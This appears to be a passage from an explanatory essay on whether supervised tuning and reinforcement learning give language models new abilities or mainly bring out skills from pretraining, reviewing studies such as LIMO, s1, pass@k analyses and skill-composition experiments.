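MATH-500 has 500 competition problems. AIME 2024 has only 30, so each problem is worth 3.3 points. That, along with differences in how the two teams sampled answers, may explain why they reported scores ten points apart for the same starting model.

The kind of solution seems to matter most. NuminaMath's solutions are ordinary worked answers, and training on 100,000 of them made the model worse, while OpenThoughts has reasoning traces from DeepSeek R1. The elaborate search for problems may have mattered less than Ye and colleagues suggest. When they randomly chose 500 problems from past AIME competitions and had R1 write the solutions, the model trained on them scored 51.5% on AIME 2024.

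Muennighoff and colleagues conclude that their full pool of 59,000 examples offers no substantial gain over the selected 1,000, but their AIME results are too uncertain to support that. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better with the full pool. They also report that a DeepSeek model of the same size, trained only with supervised tuning on 800,000 examples, scored 72.6%. DeepSeek used a different teacher model, so the extra data may not explain all of the difference. Still, a thousand examples were enough for a strong score, though not the best available.

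Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that their result arose because the model had already seen a lot of reasoning in pretraining, and tuning "just activates" the ability. They compare this to LIMA's hypothesis. Two details support their explanation. Knowledge of correct solutions can't have been the main thing the model learned from tuning, because a grading model judged only 53.6% of the solutions in the training set correct. The tuned model also improved without further training when the researchers stopped it from ending its reasoning and added the word "Wait". It often went on to correct its own mistake, and its AIME score rose to 56.7%.

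But both teams started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already post-trained, rather than from a base model. The ability that 817 examples brought out may have come partly from that earlier post-training. The experiments are good evidence that the ability existed before the final round of tuning, but they can't show that it came from pretraining. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) overlooks this when it concludes from the s1 result that reasoning ability is "latent in pretrained weights".

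Researchers have since applied the idea to agent tasks, in which a model works through a job with tools. *LIMI* (2025) reports that a model trained on 78 examples of such tasks scored 53.7 points higher than one trained on 10,000. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (October 2026) finds that fewer than 1,000 well-chosen examples are often enough to improve reasoning, and that adding more can do harm.

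### How much the starting model explains

Under the LIMO hypothesis, newer models need little tuning data because of the mathematics in their pretraining. Ye and colleagues tested this by training an older model of the same size, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. It reached 10.0% on AIME and about 60% on MATH-500, compared with 57.1% and 94.8% for the newer model. The starting model matters a great deal, but the two Qwen models differ in post-training as well as pretraining data, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to mathematics in pretraining.

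In *NaturalThoughts*, Li, Emad and colleagues (2025) tried the LIMO data on a different model family. It raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's MATH-500 score only from 49.1% to 56.5%. Their own dataset contains DeepSeek R1's reasoning traces on questions from many fields. Training on a thousand random examples from it did slightly better, at 57.8%, and scores kept rising up to 500,000 examples. They ran similar experiments on a Qwen model of nearly the same size, so the results show how long Qwen's initial advantage lasts as the data grows.

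| Tuning data | Examples | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 49.1% | 69.7% | 20.6 |
| NaturalThoughts, random | 10,000 | 61.3% | 79.0% | 17.7 |
| NaturalThoughts, random | 100,000 | 67.5% | 80.8% | 13.3 |
| NaturalThoughts, random | 500,000 | 72.3% | 83.1% | 10.8 |
| OpenThoughts3 | 10,000 | 72.3% | 83.2% | 10.9 |
| OpenThoughts3 | 100,000 | 82.2% | 88.1% | 5.9 |

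With 100,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, a dataset better suited to MATH-500, Llama closes most of the 20-point gap on that benchmark. Some of the narrowing is inevitable as scores approach 100%, but the models score 82% and 88%, so both still have room to improve.

A better-prepared model therefore needs fewer examples to reach a given score, as Ye and colleagues say. But a large tuning set can make up for much of what a less prepared model lacks. Llama may have had the same ability as Qwen and needed more examples to show it. Or tuning may have taught Llama what Qwen had learned earlier, in which case much of Llama's skill at these problems came from post-training. These scores don't rule out the second possibility, which is a real problem for the strong formulation.

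The benefit of more tuning data also depends on model size. Increasing the tuning data for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raised its MATH-500 score by only about 2 points, from 86.3% to 88.5%, and its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, by about 4 points. "Less is more" is thus closer to the truth for large, recent models than for the 7B and 8B models used in most 2024 experiments.

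Small datasets may also leave weaknesses that benchmarks miss. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen base model on the LIMO data and on larger sets of about 8,000 examples, then measured how well the models recovered after their reasoning went wrong. Versions trained on the small sets had similar benchmark scores but differed widely in how well they recovered, while versions trained on the larger sets were much more consistent.

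### More examples or more training

The studies that found steady gains from more data did not separate the effect of more examples from the effect of more training, because a model that makes the same number of passes through a larger set also trains for longer. In Raghavendra and colleagues' maths experiments, the 8B model received 150 parameter updates with 100 examples and about 1,400 with 7,500. Li and colleagues gave their models ten passes through 1,000 examples and eight passes through 500,000, which is 400 times as much training.

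In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained the Olmo 3 7B base model on long reasoning traces, always for 51,200 updates with one example per update. The model averaged 17% on two years of AIME problems and GPQA after one pass through 51,200 different examples, and 39% after 32 passes through 1,600 examples. The Qwen3 4B and 8B base models also did better with fewer examples and more repetition, although too much repetition lowered their scores again.

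So the 2024 study, which made three passes through 100 examples, may greatly understate what 100 examples can do. The number of different examples still mattered. In one comparison with 25,600 updates, 16 passes through 1,600 examples led to an average of 35.5%, while 32 passes through 800 led to 30.1%.

Much of the benefit of repetition came from models learning to finish their answers. Models trained on each example once finished only 24% of their answers and hit the length limit on the rest. After 32 passes, they finished 89%. Learning when to stop is a matter of format, but it more than doubled scores on difficult tests. Training on solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones. After 16 passes through 400 examples, the model scored 40.0% on AIME 2024 when trained on wrong solutions and 37.3% when trained on correct ones. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest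 that the wrong solutions may come from harder problems, which could be useful to train on.

These results favour the view that the examples teach a general way of working rather than particular mathematics, but the quality of the reasoning in the examples also matters. Olmo's average reached 35.5% at best with traces from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but only 21.6% with traces from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. If models learned only to reason at length and then stop, the choice of teacher model should make less difference.

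Kopiczko and colleagues suggest, as one interpretation, that tuning may mostly elicit capabilities from the pretrained model, but they leave the cause open. Their starting models had no instruction tuning, which makes their experiment a better test of this idea than LIMO or s1. However, Olmo 3's midtraining data included thinking traces, so the model had already been trained on this kind of reasoning before tuning. Whether that training counts as pretraining depends on where one draws the boundary between pretraining and tuning.

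*Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (November 2026) reports that a little supervised tuning was enough to teach a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model the form of a solution, and that the model's reasoning improved during the reinforcement learning that followed. These results agree with the 2024 finding that models learn form early, but they come from one small model.

### A hundred news events

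For facts, it is easier to establish that something is new. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama 3 8B's pretraining data ends, and wrote a direct question and a multi-step question for each. For example, the direct question might ask which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify (Miley Cyrus), and the multi-step one who that artist's father is (Billy Ray Cyrus). They then took two models, the base model and one already tuned on multi-step questions about older facts, and tuned both on the direct questions, with answers that described the event.

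| Model | Direct questions, before | Direct questions, after | Multi-step questions, before | Multi-step questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8% | 65% | 12% | 37% |
| First tuned for reasoning | 32% | 81% | 27% | 55% |

The rise from 8% to 65% overstates how much the base model learned about the news, because the 8% partly reflects how badly the model answers questions. Tuning for reasoning had already raised the direct score to 32%, without any information from after March 2023. Some of those answers may have been good guesses, and some events may have been foreseeable or present in the pretraining data.

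The direct scores also come from the same questions the models trained on, so a model could do well by memorising the answers. When the researchers trained the reasoning-tuned model on plain descriptions of the events, its direct score rose only from 32% to 34%. The multi-step questions are a better test because the models had not trained on them. For example, to name Miley Cyrus's father, a model has to combine the new fact with one from pretraining. Scores on these questions rose by 25 points for the base model and 28 for the reasoning-tuned model. Tuning therefore did add facts that the models could use, though much less reliably than the direct scores suggest.

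The researchers also tried giving the models the relevant event in the prompt, with no training on the news. The base model still answered only 49% of direct questions and 34% of multi-step ones correctly. After tuning on LIMA's 1,000 examples it scored 58% and 48%, and after tuning for reasoning it scored 86% and 71%. If the base model's only problem had been not knowing how to reply to a question, LIMA's data should have fixed most of it. The further gain from reasoning examples suggests that they also taught the model to use information, or made it do so more reliably. With 100 questions, differences of a few points could be chance, but the gap between 48% and 71% is less likely to be.

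### Slow learning and false answers

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied how learning new facts affects a model's existing knowledge. They used a mid-sized version of Google's PaLM 2 and questions based on Wikidata, such as who founded a certain organisation or where a town is. To decide what the model already knew, they asked it each question 170 times, using ten different prompts, and classed a fact as unknown only if the model never got it right. They found that 36% of the facts were unknown, and 24% were so well known that the model's most probable answer was right with every prompt.

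They then tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly. By the time it did best on other questions, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned most of the known examples but only a few of the unknown ones. With 50 passes, it learned them all, but it also became worse at questions about other facts. A simple formula describes its accuracy on the test:

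$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

$|D|$ is the size of the training set, and the two values of $N$ count the known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far. If half of the examples are unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of about 40.6% when the model has learned all the known examples and none of the unknown ones, and about 36.4% when it has learned them all.

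The damage was worse when all the training facts were unknown. On test questions that the original model had reliably answered, accuracy fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data. Gekhman and colleagues interpret this as the model learning to give answers that its knowledge doesn't support. In a set where half the facts were unknown, they replaced the answers to those facts with "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions that the model still answered stayed at 61.8% however long it trained.

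The study supports the strong formulation for facts, since tuning was a slow and damaging way to add them, but it also counts against the weak one. Gekhman and colleagues compared training on facts that the original model always got right with training on facts that it only sometimes got right. On new questions of the "sometimes" kind, the model scored 60.1% after training on the first set and 69.9% after training on the second. Both sets had the same question-and-answer format, so format can't explain the difference. Training on the second set made the model better at recalling facts that it had previously recalled only some of the time, which is elicitation but not a change of style.

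All these results come from one model and short factual questions. According to later research described in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), the false answers may occur because a model that has learned a new fact gives the words of its answer a higher probability even in unrelated contexts.

By 2026, researchers had better methods for adding facts. *PASTA* (2026) trains a model on paraphrases of recent news articles and on questions about them, then uses preference training to discourage false answers. Accuracy on questions about the news rose from 2% to 82%, while the model kept its general language abilities. So learning facts after pretraining doesn't always cause the damage that Gekhman and colleagues saw. But using a new fact in other contexts is still difficult, and *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*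 (2026) tries to explain why.

Experiments like these need to check that a fact really is new to the model. A fact is likely to be new if it dates from after the pretraining data ends, and *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (2025) chose Llama 2 partly because its data ends in September 2022. Failing to answer a question is weaker evidence, because a model can also fail on older facts that are obscure. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) found that a model knew none of the drug approvals from 2024 to 2026 in its test but could answer 53% of questions about household drugs. The cut-off date may not explain this gap, because the model also failed on every rocket mission in the test from before 2024, and on Abel Prize winners as far back as Andrew Wiles in 2016. The pretraining data may have included these older facts without the model becoming able to recall them,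 in which case later training could have strengthened a faint memory.

### "Entirely" and "almost entirely"

The news experiment refutes the claim that a model's knowledge comes entirely from pretraining, since at least some of the hundred events must have been new to Llama 3. The result is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' weaker claim that knowledge comes "almost entirely" from pretraining, because a few dozen facts add very little to what a model already knows. The reasoning-tuned model answered 49 more direct questions after training on the news, whereas Gekhman and colleagues' model could answer 64% of a broad sample of Wikidata questions at least some of the time before any tuning.

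It also matters whether developers use alignment tuning to add facts. Raghavendra and colleagues built a training set for that purpose, but most developers have reasons not to. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta matched the examples in Llama 3's instruction tuning to what the model already knew from pretraining, partly to avoid false answers. Such a model's knowledge comes almost entirely from pretraining partly because its developers chose tuning examples that add few new facts.

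If a developer tuned a model on millions of documents containing new facts, tuning might supply a large share of the model's knowledge. But supervised tuning uses the same next-token objective as pretraining, so with that much new text the main difference would be that tuning comes later. Defenders of the strong formulation could reasonably call it more pretraining.

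## Reinforcement learning and the limits of the base model

Supervised tuning gives a model answers to imitate, so one can describe a large enough amount of it as more pretraining. In reinforcement learning on checkable problems, the model learns from its own attempts instead, and any skill the base model lacked must come from post-training.

Reinforcement learning is a harder test of the strong formulation than chat tuning. Developers use chat tuning mostly to set a model's manner, so few would be surprised if it added little skill. In reinforcement learning on maths or code, the reward depends on whether the answer is right, and the gains can be large, like the fivefold rise on AIME 2024 that the Qwen team studied. Researchers agree about the gains but disagree about whether they come from new skill or from eliciting skill the base model already had.

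### How right answers train a model

For each problem $x$, the model samples several responses $y$, and a program gives each one a reward $r$ of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to raise the average reward:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model's distribution over responses. Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called GRPO, which scores each response against the others for the same problem:

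$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If 2 of 8 responses are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right responses score about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6, so the algorithm raises the probability of the right responses and lowers that of the wrong ones. If all 8 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. Training therefore has to start from successes the model already has occasionally, and much of the dispute is about how rare those can be.

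### What pass@k measures

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each answer is right with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A base model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a pass@128 of $1-0.98^{128}$, or about 92%. If reinforcement learning raises its success rate to 50%, pass@1 rises by 48 points, but pass@128 can rise by only about 8, because the base model was already likely to succeed at least once in 128 attempts. A large gain at $k=1$ that nearly vanishes at large $k$ is thus a sign of elicitation. If the trained model solves a problem that the base model fails to solve even at large $k$, that is some evidence of a new skill.

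Researchers don't know $p$, so they sample $n$ answers, count the number $c$ that are correct, and estimate pass@k as

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of possible sets of $k$ answers, drawn from the $n$, that contain no correct answer. With 10 answers of which 2 are correct, 56 of the 120 possible sets of three contain only wrong answers, so the estimated pass@3 is 53%. A benchmark's score is the average over its problems.

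### Base models that catch up

The best-known evidence for elicitation is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers sampled up to 1,024 answers per maths problem from base models and from the same models after reinforcement learning. The models, all from 2024, were Llama 3.1 8B and several Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained versions did much better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts.

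The team also trained Qwen2.5 7B on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of very hard competition problems, and tested it at several stages. The Omni-MATH scores in this table are for 821 problems the model had not trained on.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
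| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Most of the gain at $k=1$ came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 had hardly changed. Most of the loss at $k=256$ came later, while the model's pass@1 on its training problems rose from 26% to 43%, far more than it rose on new problems. The narrowing may therefore come less from reinforcement learning itself than from training on the same 2,000 problems for too long. Yue and colleagues also tried five other algorithms. At $k=256$, three of the six ended slightly above the base model on the new Omni-MATH problems, and all six did on MATH-500. It is therefore safer to say that the base model catches up with the trained models at large $k$ than that it overtakes them.

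Results on individual problems are similar. The 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On about 50 consecutive coding problems, an instruction-tuned model solved 23 and the version trained from it solved 20, including one that the instruction-tuned model never solved.

These results fit the strong formulation because training mostly made rare successes common. They don't fit the weak formulation if "alignment" includes reinforcement learning, since solving two and a half times as many new problems at the first attempt is more than a change in format.

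In the same study, however, a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek made by tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on reasoning traces from its much stronger R1 scored well above its base at every $k$. Tuning on a stronger model's reasoning is also post-training, and it seems to have let the model solve problems that its base could not. The study therefore supports the strong formulation for reinforcement learning but not for post-training in general.

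### Formats and habits from pretraining

Nobody outside Alibaba knows exactly what data the Qwen models were pretrained on. To avoid this problem, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, pretrained their own models, of 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on a known mixture of mathematical text. The mixture included three collections of solved problems with recognisable styles. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 have solutions in two different styles of code, and OpenMathInstruct2 has solutions in prose.

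The researchers then applied reinforcement learning on grade-school maths. Within one pass through the problems, the 150-million-parameter model wrote almost all its answers in the style of TinyGSM, and its accuracy rose fastest during that shift. Pass@64 fell slightly by the end. The 1-billion-parameter model, pretrained on the same mixture, converged on prose, which had been its rarest style at the start. When the mixture contained eight copies of OpenMathInstruct1, however, the small model converged on that dataset's style even though its TinyGSM-style answers had been more accurate, and its overall accuracy dropped.

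LIMA defines alignment as teaching a model which "subdistribution of formats" to use, and these experiments are close to a literal case of that. But the formats were also methods of solving problems, so a change of format could also improve a model's maths. A very small model probably makes fewer mistakes when it writes a short program than when it reasons in prose. Choosing between formats also can't be the whole explanation, because a model pretrained on TinyGSM alone improved too.

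Formatting can also inflate scores. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) marked the answers of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, in two ways. Strict marking required the right answer inside a certain wrapper, while lenient marking required only the right answer. A short run of reinforcement learning raised strict accuracy from 5.0% to 17.5%, but lenient accuracy changed much less, because the model had mainly learned to put its answers in the required wrapper.

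The researchers found the same pattern inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, and tracked the same features across 13 checkpoints from the training run. The features that strengthened were mostly for line breaks between steps, the edges of formulas and arithmetic signs, while features for the objects and units in a problem weakened. When the researchers artificially strengthened the first group in the original model, its strict accuracy rose to 19.2%, about the same as after training. This is good evidence that the weak formulation extends to reinforcement learning, at least for short training of a small model.

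Du and colleagues also looked for problems that a model could solve only after reinforcement learning. They found 29 grade-school problems for which Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's most probable answer was wrong before training and which it answered correctly after training. The base model solved every one of them at least once in 64 attempts. These problems weren't very hard for it, though, since it solved them in 23.5% of single attempts.

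### Lucky guesses and usable skill

A model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, so a high pass@k doesn't always mean that it can solve a problem. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a pass@1024 of about 64%. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, which a model answered correctly in fewer than 5% of attempts. On grade-school maths, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME, after the team removed easily guessed questions, it had at least one for 5 of 6. The trained model did similarly, with 23 of 25 and 4 of 6. Code is harder to get right by luck because it must pass every test, and the coding results followed the same pattern as the maths.

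It is still hard to tell a sound solution from a lucky one. One of the two solutions that the team prints as examples of correct reasoning is for a problem about how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The base model sets up the right equation, but it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then writes 805 where it needs 905. The two mistakes cancel out, and it gets the right answer, 73.

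The estimates are also coarse at the largest $k$, where they matter most. Yue and colleagues set $n$ equal to the largest $k$ on each curve, so at that point a problem counts as fully solved if even one answer is right, including by a guess.

Even a sound solution may be of little use if it is rare. A model with a 2% success rate needs 50 attempts on average, and someone has to recognise the one that worked. A programmer with good tests can do that, but a person asking a question nobody has answered before usually can't. Yue and colleagues say they use pass@k to find the boundary of a model's ability, not to measure its practical value. They also admit that with an astronomically large $k$, even random text would contain a solution.

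LIMA's definition doesn't specify how often a model must succeed to have a capability, so the choice of $k$, the number of attempts allowed, sets that threshold. If one success in 1,024 attempts is enough, reinforcement learning adds very little that is new, but if success must be reliable, it routinely creates capabilities.

### Teaching f and g but not f(g(x))

Ordinary maths benchmarks are a poor test of whether reinforcement learning teaches new skills, because pretraining has covered so much of the material. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented a task in which they could control what the model knew. Each skill is a function that changes a string of characters in a fixed way. The model first learned the functions one at a time, through ordinary next-token training. It then trained by reinforcement learning on problems that required applying one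 function to the output of another.

Suppose that $f$ moves the first digit of a string to the end and $g$ adds 3 to the first digit. Applying $f$ to 12345 gives 23451, and applying $g$ to that gives 53451. Applying $g$ first and then $f$ gives 23454. A model that can compute each function perfectly must still apply them in the right order and keep track of the string in between.

After reinforcement learning, the model could solve combinations it had not seen in training, including ones with more than two functions, which were longer than any it had trained on. The ability also carried over to a different task without training on that task's combinations, as long as the model already had the task's basic skills. Next-token training on the same data had none of these effects. In a blog post about the work, Yuan and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on single functions alone made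 the model excellent at those functions but still unable to combine them.

A defender of the strong formulation could reply that every base model has already learned to carry out steps in order from recipes, sums and computer code, and that training only taught this one to do the same with strings. That is possible, but it stretches "capability" to include a general ability that the model could not use on this task. The weak formulation is harder to defend, because keeping track of intermediate results is not a matter of format in any ordinary sense.

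Yuan and colleagues also think the pass@k studies tested the wrong problems. In their own tests, the gap between base and trained models closes at large $k$ only on problems where the base model's pass@k was already decent.

Other experiments also indicate that models must practise combining skills, but their results differ on whether that practice must begin before reinforcement learning. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate maths skills until they often scored above 69% on each, but they nearly always failed on problems that required two together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, while practice on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on chains of three to five algebra problems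 worked only if earlier supervised tuning had included chains of two. Without those, the model didn't improve at all, even though it could do each part. *Select and Improve* describes this as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

The effect also appears outside invented tasks. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of ordinary maths problems, in which the second needed the answer to the first, and tested them on chains of three. An 8-billion-parameter model reached 74% accuracy after reinforcement learning on pairs, compared with 46% after reinforcement learning on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78% and 58%. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. It found that models learned to handle more numbers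 than in training, and solutions with a structure they had not seen.

Accuracy alone doesn't show that a base model couldn't have found these solutions with more attempts. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, tested this with a small model pretrained on chains of symbol replacements, so they knew exactly what was in its pretraining data. After training with a reward only for the final answer, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more samples. Supervised tuning on the model's own correct answers helped at first and then levelled off. This is some of the clearest evidence against the view that reinforcement learning only makes known solutions more frequent, though it comes from an artificial language.

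### Earlier starts and longer runs

The effect of reinforcement learning may depend on the model's earlier training. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them high-quality maths, and saved copies along the way. They then applied reinforcement learning directly to these copies, using grade-school maths problems. For a copy that had seen only 4 billion tokens, pass@1 rose from about 2% to about 18%, and pass@32 also rose substantially.

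When the researchers added supervised tuning on worked solutions first, reinforcement learning produced the familiar narrowing: it still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They suggest that the model had already seen solutions to these problems during supervised tuning, so reinforcement learning only refined what the model had learned.

This explanation doesn't easily account for the results of Yue and colleagues, whose maths models narrowed even though they also went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Perhaps Qwen's pretraining data already contained many solved problems and so had the same effect as supervised tuning. Bansal and colleagues also stopped at $k = 32$, whereas some base models in the earlier study needed hundreds of attempts to match the trained ones. The results for the earliest copies are also fragile, because some runs failed depending on the random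 seed and the reported figures come from runs that worked.

On harder competition problems, direct reinforcement learning did less well than supervised tuning. Enlarging the model to 4 billion parameters didn't change how much it gained, but adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pretraining did, and direct reinforcement learning then matched supervised tuning. So even in the study that most directly challenges a fixed limit, the gain from reinforcement learning depends heavily on what the model learned in pretraining. The strong formulation can accommodate this dependence more easily than it can the rise in pass@32.

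Longer reinforcement learning may also extend what a model can solve. Du and colleagues cite *ProRL* (2025) as evidence for this, and their own longer run partly supports it. After the short run had apparently levelled off, they continued for 2,000 steps, and lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which means the model was getting more answers right, not just presenting them better. They describe this as a modest gain in reasoning, but without a comparison at large $k$ it could still be elicitation.

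Training length can't be the only condition, because pass@256 fell as training went on in the 450-step Qwen experiment. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) proposes two others, based on controlled experiments. Pretraining must have covered little of the task, and the training problems must be just beyond what the model can do reliably. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 under those conditions, but not on tasks that pretraining had covered well. This would explain why studies of standard maths benchmarks mostly found that reinforcement learning elicited existing skills, while studies of invented tasks often found new ones.

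### Reweighting answers or extending reach

Two papers from 2026 try to replace the question of whether reinforcement learning adds skill with a more precise one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) defines a model's "accessible support" as everything it can produce in practice, given limited sampling, search and training. Elicitation makes something within that range more likely, while creation brings in something from outside it. Either can happen in supervised tuning or in reinforcement learning.

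Their argument starts from a standard result. Developers often add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original. The best possible distribution of responses is then

$$q^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,p_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

When reinforcement learning penalizes a model for moving away from the original model, the optimal probability of a response is $p_0 e^{R/\beta}/Z$, where $p_0$ is the original model's probability for that response, $R$ is the reward, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose right answers have a total probability of 2% and earn a reward of 1, wrong answers earn 0, and $\beta$ is 0.2. The odds of a right answer are then multiplied by $e^5$, or about 148, and its probability rises from 2% to 75%. A large jump in a benchmark score can therefore come entirely from reweighting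 responses the original model could already produce. But if $p_0$ is zero for a response, no reward can make the trained model produce it.

Language models give nearly every string of words some tiny probability, so almost any solution is possible, but some are too rare to turn up. Li and Liu distinguish complete solutions that appear occasionally, which ordinary reinforcement learning can make common, from solutions behind a "barrier", which require a series of unlikely steps. They argue that getting past a barrier requires something besides a reward for the final answer, such as search that keeps promising partial solutions, rewards for intermediate steps, or tools. Supervised tuning can also extend what a model can do if the examples come from a better source, as R1's reasoning traces did for the 7B model.

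The formula is limited because it treats each problem separately, whereas a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. The experiments with string functions suggest that rewarding a model for combining two functions can make it better at combining four, even if it never produced a correct solution of that length in training. Ordinary rewards may therefore expand what a model can do more than the formula implies. Li and Liu also concede that there is no single way to measure accessible support. Someone who samples 1,000 answers may describe a gain as elicitation when someone who samples 10 would describe it as creation.

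### Whole solutions and component skills

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) proposes measuring, before reinforcement learning begins, how often the model produces a complete correct solution within a realistic number of samples and how reliably it performs each component step when told which step to take. If both rates are high, reinforcement learning should amplify existing solutions, with large gains at $k=1$ and small ones at large $k$. If the model can perform the steps but rarely produces whole solutions, it has trouble combining them. If it lacks a step, it has to learn that step first, and rewarding final answers is unlikely to help.

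Qu tested this on three small models, using the two operations from the example above, F (rotate the string) and G (add 3 to the first digit, going back to 0 after 9). Supervised tuning taught some copies of each model only F and others both operations. Some copies then received 100 or 300 examples of mixed problems, which need both operations. All copies went through the same reinforcement learning, and Qu tested them on 150 new mixed problems, with 64 attempts at each. Copies that had learned only F and received either no mixed examples or 100 solved none of the problems before or after reinforcement learning. The table gives the results for the other copies, averaged over three training runs.

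| Model | Supervised tuning | Pass@1, before → after | Pass@64, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | F, 300 mixed | 0.3% → 17.2% | 3.3% → 37.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | F and G | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | F and G, 100 mixed | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | F and G, 300 mixed | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | F, 300 mixed | 0.1% → 23.4% | 2.0% → 24.2% |
| Gemma-3-1B | F and G | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 50.0% |
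| Gemma-3-1B | F and G, 100 mixed | 54.8% → 97.9% | 63.3% → 99.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | F and G, 300 mixed | 96.0% → 98.9% | 98.7% → 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | F, 300 mixed | 0.5% → 39.9% | 9.3% → 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | F and G | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | F and G, 100 mixed | 4.6% → 31.1% | 7.3% → 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | F and G, 300 mixed | 19.2% → 86.8% | 53.3% → 97.1% |

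Both Qwen models could perform F and G almost perfectly, but they never solved a mixed problem, and reinforcement learning made no difference. With 100 mixed examples, they solved a few, and reinforcement learning then raised their scores substantially.

Gemma seems to be an exception, since its success rate on the test problems rose from zero to about half. Qu later checked the training logs and found that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. Those few chance combinations of skills were enough for reinforcement learning to build on. A difference like this could also explain why *Select and Improve* disagrees with Yuan and colleagues. A model that combines its skills by chance once in 10,000 attempts can learn from reward, unlike one that never does, but both may fail every attempt in a test with 64 attempts.

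The experiments support the first of the two measurements much better than the second. Copies of the model that had learned F and then seen 300 mixed examples scored close to zero when tested on G alone, yet they used G correctly inside some complete solutions, so the separate test missed a skill they had. Qu acknowledges that the results don't yet show that measuring component skills predicts anything beyond what full solutions do.

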